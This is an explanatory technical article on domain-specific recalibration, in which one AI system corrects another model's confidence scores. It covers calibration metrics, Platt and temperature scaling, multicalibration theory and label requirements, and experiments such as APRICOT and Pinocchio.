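# Domain-specific recalibration of one AI system's outputs by another

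## What a recalibration layer is and how it works

Recalibration corrects probabilities using the track record of past predictions. If a weather service gives an 80% chance of rain on many days and rain falls on only 65% of them, a sensible reader treats its 80% as 65%. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, trace the study of such errors back to meteorology. In machine learning, a recalibration layer is a rule that takes the probability or score a model has produced and returns a corrected one. The model and its answers stay the same. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) notes that the standard methods operate only on the confidence.

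A recalibration layer can apply a different correction to each domain, meaning a set of inputs that share a subject, a source or a task. A language model may be overconfident in law and underconfident in geography, and a separate correction for each could repair both errors. A second AI system, the overseer, could learn where the first system, the target model, makes such errors, publish each correction as a rule ("overconfident in law: read 80% as 65%") and apply it automatically. Much of the research concerns a simpler method, a small statistical map that researchers fit to graded answers.

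### Which outputs a layer can correct

In the simplest case, the target model answers a single question and gives a probability that its answer is right. For instance, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models to answer with a letter from A to D and give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and told them that 25 means a pure guess.

Forecasts of events are scored against what happens, often much later, rather than by grading an answer. A 10% forecast of rain is a fairly firm prediction of a dry day, while 10% confidence in one's own answer means the answer is probably wrong. Overconfidence in forecasts therefore usually means probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recalibration corrects it by raising the low ones and lowering the high ones.

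An AI judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs, produces a third kind of number. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), judges scored the correctness of answers in eight domains from 0 to 1. Here the judge is the target model, because the layer corrects its scores. One can correct each grade individually. Correcting only the average over many grades is a separate statistical problem with its own methods.

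### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if things to which it gives probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. For confidence in answers, the condition is

P(answer is right | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so no single answer can confirm or refute it. The signed gap is mean confidence minus the share of correct answers, so it is positive when a model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. The direction can vary by task within one model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions that only someone who had been present could answer.

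Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of their numerical values. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Two further measures recur throughout the literature. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

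ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) · |accuracy in bin *b* − mean confidence in bin *b*|.

The result depends somewhat on the width of the bins. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who gives 50% to every answer scores 0.25.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, describe a model whose probabilities were poorly calibrated but still helped discriminate between problems it solved and problems it didn't. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, with a probability for each. After an audit, 87 remained. The mean stated probability was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine, or 10.3%. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it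 had answered 50% every time. The ECE was 0.513, nearly the whole gap between the mean probability and the solve rate, because the model was overconfident in every bin. Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 5% of the 42 problems with probabilities in the fifties and three of the eight in the eighties. Nine successes allow only a rough estimate, but the model's ranking of the problems evidently carried some information about which ones it would solve.

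The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it cannot show on its own whether a model is well calibrated. *Probability calibration*, a page in the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that a model can have a lower Brier score despite worse calibration if its discrimination is much better. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same Brier score, 0.103, but their ECEs were 0.069 and 0.086, respectively.

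### Law and geography: a worked example

Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers, 500 in law and 500 in geography. It gets 325 of the law questions right (65%) and 475 of the geography questions right (95%), for a total of 800 out of 1,000 (80%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) across the pooled answers is therefore zero, even though it is 15 points overconfident in law and 15 points underconfident in geography.

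At 80%, each right answer costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong answer costs 0.8² = 0.64. The pooled Brier score is therefore

(800 × 0.04 + 200 × 0.64) / 1,000 = (32 + 128) / 1,000 = 0.160.

If the recalibration layer replaces 80% with 65% in law and with 95% in geography, the squared error in law is 0.35² = 0.1225 for a right answer and 0.65² = 0.4225 for a wrong one. In geography, it is 0.05² = 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.95² = 0.9025 for a wrong one.

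| Domain | Right | Wrong | Brier score at 80% | Corrected confidence | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 325 | 175 | 0.2500 | 65% | 0.2275 |
| Geography | 475 | 25 | 0.0700 | 95% | 0.0475 |
| Both | 800 | 200 | 0.1600 | by domain | 0.1375 |

The Brier score falls by 0.0225 in each domain, which is 0.15², the square of the error that the correction removed. This follows from a standard identity that Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) set out in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. The Brier score equals the average squared calibration error plus the variance that remains among outputs with the same confidence score. In law that variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, and only a better way of telling right answers from wrong ones could reduce it.

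Detommaso and colleagues give a similar example of a model that is perfectly calibrated overall but overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in data. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, they asked the open model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and scored its confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. Confidence tracked accuracy closely over the whole set. It remained satisfactory for Americans and French people but was badly off for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Statisticians call the error from such hidden differences grouping loss, and Chen and colleagues address it by calibrating each group separately. When groups overlap, the corresponding requirement is multicalibration, which means calibration within every group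 on a list at once.

Law may well be a realistic example of a domain where a model is poorly calibrated. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini had notably higher calibration error and Brier scores in law and engineering than in the other domains of MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects.

### The three standard maps

A recalibration map gives an output for every input probability, whereas the rule "read 80% as 65%" doesn't cover an input of 90%. Two of the three standard maps work on log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. A probability of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.386, while 65% has log-odds of 0.619.

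Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one fitted number, the temperature *T*. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and one below 1 moves it away from 50%. The law correction needs *T* = 1.386 / 0.619 = 2.24, which turns 90% into 73%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a calibration method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) and used it to cut the ECE of one 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

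Platt scaling uses two numbers, a slope *a* and a shift *b*:

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* · log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*,

where *p* is the original probability and *q* the corrected one. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, devised the method for an older family of classifiers whose raw scores are not probabilities. Temperature scaling is the special case *a* = 1/*T*, *b* = 0. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.77, 80% again becomes 65%, but 90% now becomes 81%.

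Isotonic regression assumes no formula. It fits the step function with the least squared error against the observed outcomes, requiring only that a higher score never map to a lower probability. In the conjecture study, the model solved three of the eight problems with probabilities in the eighties and failed at the only one in the nineties. Isotonic regression would merge these two bands into a single step at three out of nine, or 33%.

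The law data cannot settle whether 90% should become 73% or 81%, since every answer there had the same stated confidence of 80%. Lin, Lin and Weng proved more generally, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, that the fitting problem for *a* and *b* is strictly convex, and so has a single best solution, unless all the scores are identical. Having a single solution is useful for a public rule, because anyone with the same scores, labels and fitting criterion should arrive at the same two numbers.

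The shift matters because no temperature can move a probability across 50%, so temperature scaling must fail on a model that always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time. Shen (2026) proved this in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* and then observed it. For Gemma3-1B on school science questions, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.687 to only 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also reports that temperature scaling was generally ineffective, whereas replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression changed ECE by no more than 0.03.

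### What a correction leaves alone

A strictly increasing map changes the probabilities but keeps the answers in the same order, and Shen proved that AUROC therefore stays the same. Such a layer could lower the conjecture-solver's average probability from 61.7% to about 10%, and its AUROC would remain 0.714.

Recalibration does not always fully preserve the ranking of confidence scores. Isotonic regression creates ties. In Shen's experiments on 11 small models, it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3. Platt scaling preserves order only when its slope is positive, and a negative slope reverses the ranking. The slope was positive in all 22 of Shen's combinations of model and task, but *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) reports a slope of −0.30 for one model on one set of arithmetic problems.

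The guarantee also applies only within a domain. In the law and geography example, every answer starts at 80% confidence, so AUROC is 0.5 both within each domain and overall. The correction ranks all geography answers above all law answers, which raises AUROC over the pooled 1,000 answers to 0.73 but leaves it at 0.5 within each domain. The layer still can't identify which law answers are wrong, but its scores now reflect that law answers are wrong more often, which is useful to someone deciding which of the 1,000 to double-check.

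### The four parts of a layer

A recalibration layer needs a way to assign each input to a domain. Sometimes the input's source is enough, as when all questions come from one known test. For other cases, Detommaso and colleagues offer two methods. One clusters prompts by their numerical representations inside a model, and the other asks a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, a task well suited to an AI overseer. If a law question is wrongly assigned to geography, the layer may give it a confidence of 95% when 65% would be right, which is twice the error of leaving the original confidence uncorrected.

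It also needs labeled outputs, meaning outputs known to be correct or incorrect. The labels may come from an answer key, human graders or later events, and producing them takes care. In the conjecture study, Khaitan and colleagues excluded two further solutions that were correct for the problems as written but exploited missing conditions. The number of labels needed depends on the map and the domain. scikit-learn's rule of thumb is that isotonic regression matches or beats Platt scaling above roughly 1,000 samples. Ma and colleagues saw substantial gains from as few as 50 labels, though they needed more on easy problem sets, where a small random sample contains few errors to learn from.

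The third part is the fitted map, which may be just two numbers per domain. Ma and colleagues fitted one to Llama-3.1-8B's judgments of whether its own answers were true. They got *a* = 0.53 and *b* = 0.48 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and *a* = 0.57 and *b* = −1.74 on a harder variant. With these values, the formula above turns a score of 90% into 84% on the ordinary problems and 38% on the hard ones. Almost all the difference comes from the shift, *b*, because the slopes, *a*, are nearly equal. Shen's temperatures vary just as widely. For Qwen2.5-7B, the temperature is 0.97 on school science and 8.94 on questions built around popular misconceptions.

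The last part is a published statement of the rule, so that others can read the correction and have it audited. For the law example, it would include the target model and its version, how the layer recognises a law question, the full map rather than just its effect on 80%, and a description of the labelled set. The size of that set matters because it affects the margin of error. With 500 law questions, the observed 65% has a margin of about 4 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. With 50 questions, the margin is about 13 points, almost as large as the 15-point correction.

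## Theory: what correction by domain can and cannot guarantee

Separate maps for law and geography work because a question seldom belongs to both subjects. But many other domains overlap. A question about the rules for prescribing opioids belongs to both law and medicine, so a layer with one map per subject could apply either of two corrections.

Suppose a target model gives 80% confidence to each of 300 answers. One hundred concern only law, and 60 of those are right. Another hundred concern only medicine, and 90 are right. The last hundred concern both subjects, and 70 are right. Accuracy is therefore 65% in law (130 out of 200) and 80% in medicine (160 out of 200), so law needs its confidence lowered to 65% and medicine needs no correction. But when the layer applies the law correction to every law question, it miscalibrates medicine. Half of the medical answers now carry 65% confidence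 and are right 70% of the time, and the other half still carry 80% and are right 90% of the time.

One could fit a separate map to each combination of subjects. That takes three maps here, but *k* overlapping domains can produce up to 2^*k* combinations. Ten domains can produce 1,024, and most of those would contain very few labelled answers.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is less demanding, since it covers only the listed groups, not every combination of them. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* as a standard of fairness for predictions about people. They worried about cases like a lender that gives every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that number equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated for the community, yet they disadvantage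 its creditworthy members.

Multicalibration prevents this if the creditworthy members form one of the listed groups. The formal definition allows for a small error α. A predictor is α-calibrated on a group if, after excluding at most a fraction α of its members, the people given probability *v* have an average true probability within α of *v*. It is α-multicalibrated if this holds for every group on the list.

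For language models, Detommaso and colleagues use a version based on squared errors, as do Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. The calibration error of confidence *f* on group *g* is

K(*f*, *g*) = Σ_*v* P(*f* = *v* | *g*) · (*v* − *u*)²,

where *u* is the share of right answers among those in *g* with confidence *v*. The confidence is multicalibrated to tolerance α if

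K(*f*, *g*) ≤ α / P(*g*) for every group *g*,

where P(*g*) is the group's share of all answers.

Dividing by P(*g*) loosens the standard for small groups. If law makes up half of all questions, a 15-point bias gives 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.011, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.01. If law makes up one question in twenty, the same bias gives 0.001, which is well within the tolerance. A claim that a layer is multicalibrated to some tolerance therefore means little for a given domain unless it also includes the domain's share of the questions.

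### The greedy algorithm

The usual method starts with the target model's own confidence, rounded to a fixed set of levels, and corrects one set of answers at a time:

1. For each group and each confidence level, find the share of labelled answers that are right.
2. Multiply the squared gap between confidence and accuracy by that set's share of all answers, and pick the set with the largest product.
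3. Replace the confidence of every answer in that set with the observed accuracy.
4. Repeat with the new confidences until every group is within tolerance.

Within the chosen set, each correction removes the squared gap between confidence *v* and accuracy *u* and leaves the variance unchanged. If the set holds a fraction *w* of all answers, the Brier score over all answers therefore falls by exactly *w*(*v* − *u*)², the product computed in step 2.

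Law and geography each have half the answers and a 15-point gap, so correcting each one lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125. Together, the two corrections lower it from 0.1600 to 0.1375.

For the 300 answers in law and medicine, with a tolerance close to zero, the algorithm takes four steps:

| Step | Answers corrected | Old confidence | New confidence | Share of all answers | Fall in Brier score |
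|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law at 80% | 80% | 65% | 2/3 | 0.0150 |
| 2 | Medicine at 80% | 80% | 90% | 1/3 | 0.0033 |
| 3 | Medicine at 65% | 65% | 70% | 1/3 | 0.0008 |
| 4 | Law at 65% | 65% | 60% | 1/3 | 0.0008 |

The Brier score falls from 0.20 to 0.18, and answers in law only end at 60%, those in both subjects at 70%, and those in medicine only at 90%, which are their true rates. Anyone publishing this correction would have to publish the steps in order. "Law at 65%" covers 200 answers after the first step but only 100 after the third, so a reader who applied the rules in a different order would get different numbers.

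The algorithm must stop eventually, because the Brier score cannot fall below zero. Detommaso and colleagues prove that it takes fewer than 4/α² rounds, which is 40,000 for a tolerance α of 0.01. This worst-case bound doesn't depend on the number of groups. Rounding the confidences to a grid can reduce accuracy slightly, by at most α in their bound. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that any existing predictor can be multicalibrated with almost no loss of accuracy, and that the corrections improve accuracy when they change the predictions a lot.

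Each round has to check every group, which is easy for fifty subjects. But an overseer might want to search a vast family, such as every group that a small program could pick out. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that this is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time must grow as some power of the number of groups. An AI overseer may still be good at guessing which groups are worth checking, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will find the miscalibrated ones.

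### Errors that cancel inside a domain

Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the groups on its list. Errors in unlisted groups can therefore cancel within a listed domain, just as the errors in law and geography cancelled in the pooled answers.

Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common inputs, A, B and C. The target model is always right on A and always wrong on B and C. Its confidence is 20% on A and C and 90% on B. One group contains A and C, another contains only B, and the tolerance is 0.2.

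At 20% confidence, the group of A and C has an accuracy of 50%. The model is underconfident by 80 points on A and overconfident by 20 points on C, and these errors partly cancel, leaving a 30-point gap. The gap contributes 2/3 × 0.3² = 0.06, which is within tolerance, so the algorithm corrects only B. With an added group containing only A, the 80-point error contributes 1/3 × 0.8² = 0.213, which is just over the tolerance, so the algorithm raises A to 100%.

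| Input | Accuracy | Original confidence | Corrected with two groups | Corrected with the group for A added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| B | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Brier score | | 0.497 | 0.227 | 0.013 |

A tolerance of 0.2 is very loose, but tightening it would not have solved the problem. With only the original two groups and a tolerance of zero, the algorithm would move A and C to 50%. Each would then be wrong by 50 points in opposite directions, so the errors would cancel completely.

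Fedorova and colleagues found the same pattern in real answers. They gave the open model Qwen3-8B questions from MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and corrected its confidence by subject. Among computer-security answers with corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, a close match. But among those where the model had considered several plausible answers in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), accuracy was only 50.0%, while mean confidence was 75.6%. Among the other 53, accuracy was 90.6% and mean confidence was 76.4%.

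These are small samples. The percentages imply about 34 answers in the less accurate set, so its accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 17 points, compared with a gap of 26 points. For the other 53 answers, the margin is about 8 points and the gap is 14. Chance alone probably doesn't explain either gap, but the researchers picked this case as an illustration, and a typical subject may show smaller gaps.

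A second language model formed the groups in this experiment by reading each chain of thought and answering fixed yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. The approach requires only that some features of the text correlate with errors in the first model's confidence, so it can work even if the text doesn't faithfully record how that model reached its answer.

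#### Which extra groups help

More groups do not always mean lower error. Fedorova and colleagues proved that extra groups can lower the final Brier score only if they are what the paper calls "internally important", which means that at least one of two conditions holds:

- At some step, correcting one of the extra groups would lower the Brier score by more than the correction the algorithm would otherwise make.
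- After the algorithm has finished with the original groups, at least one of the extra groups is still outside the tolerance.

The proof is that if neither condition holds, the algorithm never selects an extra group, so it takes the same steps as before and ends with the same confidences.

Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee an improvement, because the algorithm looks only one step ahead. In a second example from the same paper, the model is always right on input D with 20% confidence, always wrong on E with 80% confidence, and right 60% of the time on F with 20% confidence. With a single group containing D and E, the algorithm corrects both fully, and the Brier score falls from 0.56 to 0.13.

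If the overseer adds a group containing all three inputs, the most valuable single step is to correct D and F together, since both have 20% confidence and their joint accuracy is 80%. All three inputs then have 80% confidence, so the layer can no longer use the score to tell D from E. The remaining errors are within the tolerance of 0.2, so the layer stops at a Brier score of 0.32. Even with zero tolerance, it would end at confidences of 50%, 50% and 60%, with a Brier score of 0.25. Adding this group therefore at least roughly doubles the final error. Because a new group can make the result worse, an overseer should test it on labelled answers that it did not use for fitting.

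### Why no layer can guarantee every single answer

If finer groups reveal more errors, the limit is to treat each question as its own group. Statisticians have studied how close to this limit one can get without assumptions about the data, mostly for prediction sets, which are ranges or lists that should contain the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. A 95% guarantee on average over all patients allows the doctor to be wrong about every patient under 25, provided that the predictions for older patients are right often enough to keep the average at 95%. Earlier work had shown that, without assumptions about the data's distribution, no useful guarantee is possible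 for each individual patient, because the predicted ranges must be infinitely long on average for almost every patient.

Barber and colleagues then tried a compromise, a guarantee for every group that makes up at least, say, 10% of patients. This fails too, because no method does essentially better than the crude one of making 99.5% ranges for everyone. If those ranges are wrong for at most 0.5% of all patients, they can't be wrong for more than 5% of any tenth of them, so every such group gets its 95%. But 99.5% ranges are usually much wider than 95% ranges. The guarantee is hard to meet because it covers every group of that size, including bizarre collections of patients with nothing in common.

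The closest result for confidence in answers is in Barber's *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020). It applies when each answer is either right or wrong and we want an interval that contains the true probability of a right answer to a new input. Suppose the target model has exactly a 65% chance of being right on each law question. Barber's formula then implies that an assumption-free 95% interval must be at least 93 percentage points wide on average, however many labels we collect.

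If no question appears twice, each comes with a single label, right or wrong. The labels look the same whether the model has a 65% chance of being right on every question or is certain to be right on 65% of them and certain to be wrong on the rest, so a valid interval must allow for both. "Read 80% as 65%" is therefore a statement about law questions as a class, and no amount of such data can make it a guarantee about the next question.

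The choice of correction method also limits what can be guaranteed. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) proved that no assumption-free guarantee of calibration is possible for Platt scaling or temperature scaling, even with unlimited labels. Both methods can turn a continuous score into a continuous range of probabilities, so there may never be two answers with the same corrected confidence, and therefore no group whose observed accuracy can be compared with it. Binning allows a guarantee because it gives all answers in a band of scores the same probability. It isn't necessarily more accurate in practice, especially when labels are few. But a published table with one row per band can rest on counts alone, while a published Platt correction depends on an assumption about the shape of the model's errors.

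#### Guarantees for a chosen list of groups

Guarantees become possible once one fixes a limited family of groups in advance. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, give a method for prediction sets that works for any finite list of groups, including overlapping ones. If the target is 90%, the set contains the true answer at least 90% of the time in every listed group. For continuous scores, the excess over 90% is at most

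(number of groups) / ((*n* + 1) × the group's share of inputs),

where *n* is the number of labelled cases. With ten groups, 1,000 labels and a group that makes up a tenth of inputs, the excess could be as much as 10 points, so the upper limit is almost 100% and rules out nothing. With 10,000 labels, it is 1 point. The lower limit of 90% holds in both cases, but with fewer labels the sets may be larger than they need to be. The guarantee is also an average over the labelled sets one might have drawn, so a layer fitted to an unlucky set could do worse.

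All these guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the labelled set. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on every law question. Half of the labelled questions are about contracts, where it is right 80% of the time, and half are about tax, where it is right 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 65%, so correcting 80% to 65% is right for the labelled set. If four out of five later questions are about tax, accuracy drops to 56% and the corrected confidence is 9 points too high.

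Listing contracts and tax as separate groups would protect against this change, because each would keep its own correct rule whatever the mix. Gibbs and colleagues prove a general version of this for prediction sets. Their guarantee still holds when the mix of inputs changes, as long as the change belongs to a family chosen in advance, such as any reweighting of the listed groups. It doesn't cover a change in how often the target model is right on a given kind of question, which a new version of that model may cause. After such an update, the overseer needs new labels.

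### How many labels a domain needs

When the true accuracy is *u*, the accuracy observed on *n* labelled answers has a standard error of √(*u*(1 − *u*)/*n*), which is the typical size of the error due to chance. At 65% accuracy, the standard error is 12 percentage points with 16 labels and 5 with 100.

A common rule of thumb is to believe in a bias once it is at least two standard errors from zero. For a bias of size *d*, this requires

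*n* = 4*u*(1 − *u*) / *d*².

For the law example, *n* = 4 × 0.2275 / 0.15², or about 40. Even with 40 labels, if the true bias is exactly 15 points, the observed bias will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Detecting a bias of this size four times out of five takes about 80 labels.

A correction can be worth making before anyone can be confident that the bias is real. A rule fitted to *n* labels removes the squared bias *d*² but adds an average squared error of *u*(1 − *u*)/*n*. The rule therefore lowers the expected Brier score when *n* exceeds *u*(1 − *u*)/*d*², a quarter of the previous number.

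| True bias at 65% accuracy | Labels for the correction to help on average | Labels for the bias to equal two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 10 | 40 |
| 10 points | 23 | 91 |
| 5 points | 91 | 364 |

If the goal is only to improve the numbers on average, an overseer can start with quite small samples. Publishing a claim of bias for others to check takes about four times as many labels. In both cases, halving the bias quadruples the number of labels needed.

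The table assumes that all answers have the same confidence, as in the law example. If confidence varies and the layer uses ten confidence bands, each with a bias of 15 points and accuracy near 65%, each band needs its own 40 labels. That makes 400 labels for the domain and 8,000 for twenty such domains. Platt scaling needs fewer labels because it uses all the answers in a domain to fit just two parameters.

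Testing many domains also produces false alarms. Among twenty domains with no bias, about one will show a bias of two standard errors or more by chance. The greedy algorithm makes this worse because it searches all groups and confidence levels for the largest apparent error, and small sets with unlucky labels are likely to stand out. Detommaso and colleagues note that multicalibration tends to overfit in practice for this reason. One of their remedies is to correct all answers in a group at or below a given confidence, instead of only those at one level, so that each estimate uses more labels.

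Using the same labels in every round creates a subtler problem. The sets that the algorithm examines depend on its earlier corrections, and hence on the labels themselves, while the usual formulas for standard errors assume that someone chose the sets beforehand. Drawing new labels for every round would solve this but would take many more labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a technique borrowed from privacy research allows one labelled sample to be used in every round. The algorithm submits its current estimate for a set and receives a noisy answer only if the estimate is far off, which limits how much the answers reveal about any single label.

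*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the number of labels must grow as the error ε permitted in the worst group, measured by ECE, gets smaller. It grows as 1/ε² for ordinary calibration without groups, and as 1/ε³ for multicalibration if the list of groups may lengthen as ε shrinks. Cutting the permitted error from 15 points to 5 therefore takes about 9 times as many labels for ordinary calibration and about 27 times as many for multicalibration. These rates ignore constants and logarithmic factors, so they don't give the actual number of labels needed. The guarantee for the original 2017 algorithm corresponds to much faster growth, 1/ε⁷.

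For a fixed list of groups, the amount of data required still grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, because one can divide the answers by their exact combination of groups and estimate the accuracy of each combination separately. But the simple bound behind this result also includes a factor of 2^*k* for *k* groups, which is about a million for twenty groups. Correcting one group at a time is therefore more practical for a long list, even though its data requirement grows faster as the permitted error shrinks.

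## Experiments: can one model learn where another is wrong?

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can predict its own mistakes better than another model can, and found very little advantage. A model could have such an advantage if it had some internal sign of doubt that never shows in its answers, which an overseer that sees only the text would miss. The researchers graded Llama-3.1-8B's answers to MMLU questions, then trained Llama itself and Qwen2.5-7B, a model from a different developer, to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were correct 69.35% of the time, and Qwen's were correct 69.0% of the time.

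Both figures are low. Llama answers about 66% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would score about 66%. With so little to predict, the test can't show much difference between predictors. On AUROC, which gives no credit for guessing the more common outcome, Llama was slightly better than Qwen at predicting Llama's answers (0.728 against 0.703). But Llama was also marginally better than Qwen at predicting Qwen's (0.737 against 0.730), so some of its advantage doesn't come from self-knowledge. Larger models showed no consistent pattern. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama-3-70B's results with 78.2% accuracy, against 77.6% for Llama-3-70B itself, but Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B each predicted their own results best, by less than one percentage point.

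When the predictor can also read the answer, its knowledge of the subject matters far more than which model wrote the answer. In that setting, Qwen2.5-72B reached an AUROC of 0.875 on Llama-3-70B's answers, while Llama-3-70B reached only 0.788 on its own. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern without any training. They had five small models assess one another's answers, and Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, including its own. On Gemma-3-4B's answers, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 0.822 and Gemma-3-4B scored 0.587.

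So using a different model as the overseer reduces accuracy little, but using a weak one can reduce it a lot. Gemma-3-4B, trained to predict Gemma-3-27B's errors, was right 79.4% of the time. Always predicting a correct answer would score 78.8%, because the larger model gets that share of MMLU questions right. A Qwen3-8B trained on the same target's answers reached only 79.6%, but another trained on the graded answers of eight different models reached 83.6%.

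### One overseer for several models

The forerunner of this work is APRICOT, which Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, built for a single target at a time. It works in four steps:

1. Collect the target's answers to about 12,000 questions and grade them.
2. Group the questions by the similarity of their numerical representations.
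3. Compute the target's accuracy in each group.
4. Train a separate, much smaller language model to read a question and its answer and output the accuracy of the group the question belongs to.

The groups act as domains that don't have to be named, and they can contain as few as three questions. If the target's true accuracy is 65%, the accuracy observed on three answers has a standard error of 28 percentage points, so the method depends on the small model to smooth out the noise across many groups. On trivia questions and questions about a given passage, the method achieved competitive calibration error for GPT-3.5 and for Vicuna-7B, an open model. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), a later thesis, describes the small model as learning how difficult each hidden category of question is for the target. It also warns that the small model is vulnerable to inputs unlike its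 training data and may be relying on shortcuts.

Xiao and colleagues' general overseer, the Qwen3-8B trained on eight models, averaged an AUROC of 0.866 across those models, compared with 0.825 for overseers trained on one model each. The general overseer was trained on eight times as many graded answers as each specialist, which may explain part of its lead. They then tested it on two models not included in its training, and on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, after training only on MMLU. Each cell gives AUROC first and ECE second.

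| Test | Target's own confidence | Overseer trained for this case | General overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen model: Phi-3-mini | 0.643 / 0.042 | 0.853 / 0.026 | 0.876 / 0.017 |
| Unseen model: Qwen3-32B | 0.861 / 0.074 | 0.876 / 0.022 | 0.877 / 0.029 |
| Unseen dataset: TriviaQA | 0.839 / 0.155 | 0.895 / 0.023 | 0.896 / 0.105 |

The overseer worked well on new models. On the new dataset, TriviaQA, it still ranked answers as well as a specialist did, but its probabilities were off by 10 points on average. Correcting the overseer itself with an ordinary recalibration layer, a smooth curve fitted to 5% of the TriviaQA data (roughly 700 graded answers), cut the ECE to 0.031 and left the AUROC at 0.896.

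Part of the general overseer's performance comes from knowing which kinds of question a target gets wrong. Xiao and colleagues trained versions of the overseer on less information and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU answers. The version given only the question had an AUROC of 0.781. Adding the letter of the chosen answer raised it to 0.852, and adding the full text of the response raised it to 0.890. A rule for a whole domain cannot capture the gain that comes from reading the answer, and it uses even less information than the question-only version because it ignores differences between questions on the same subject.

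### Pinocchio

*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to recent commercial models, many of which expose only their text output. Its overseer takes as input the question, any accompanying image, the target's answer, and two optional tags naming the benchmark and the target model. It does not receive the target's stated confidence, so it replaces that number instead of correcting it.

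Pinocchio is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It assigns a raw score *z* to each of two possible outputs, "correct" and "incorrect", and converts the scores to a probability:

P(correct) = exp(*z*_correct) / (exp(*z*_correct) + exp(*z*_incorrect)).

Hayes and colleagues trained Pinocchio on 32,419 responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3, on 20 benchmarks. The main difficulty was finding enough errors, because strong models now get nearly everything right on many popular tests. They therefore favoured benchmarks where accuracy was between 20% and 80%, and more than half of the training examples involve images, where strong models still fail often. They tested Pinocchio on 1,953 responses to questions it had not seen in training.

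| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
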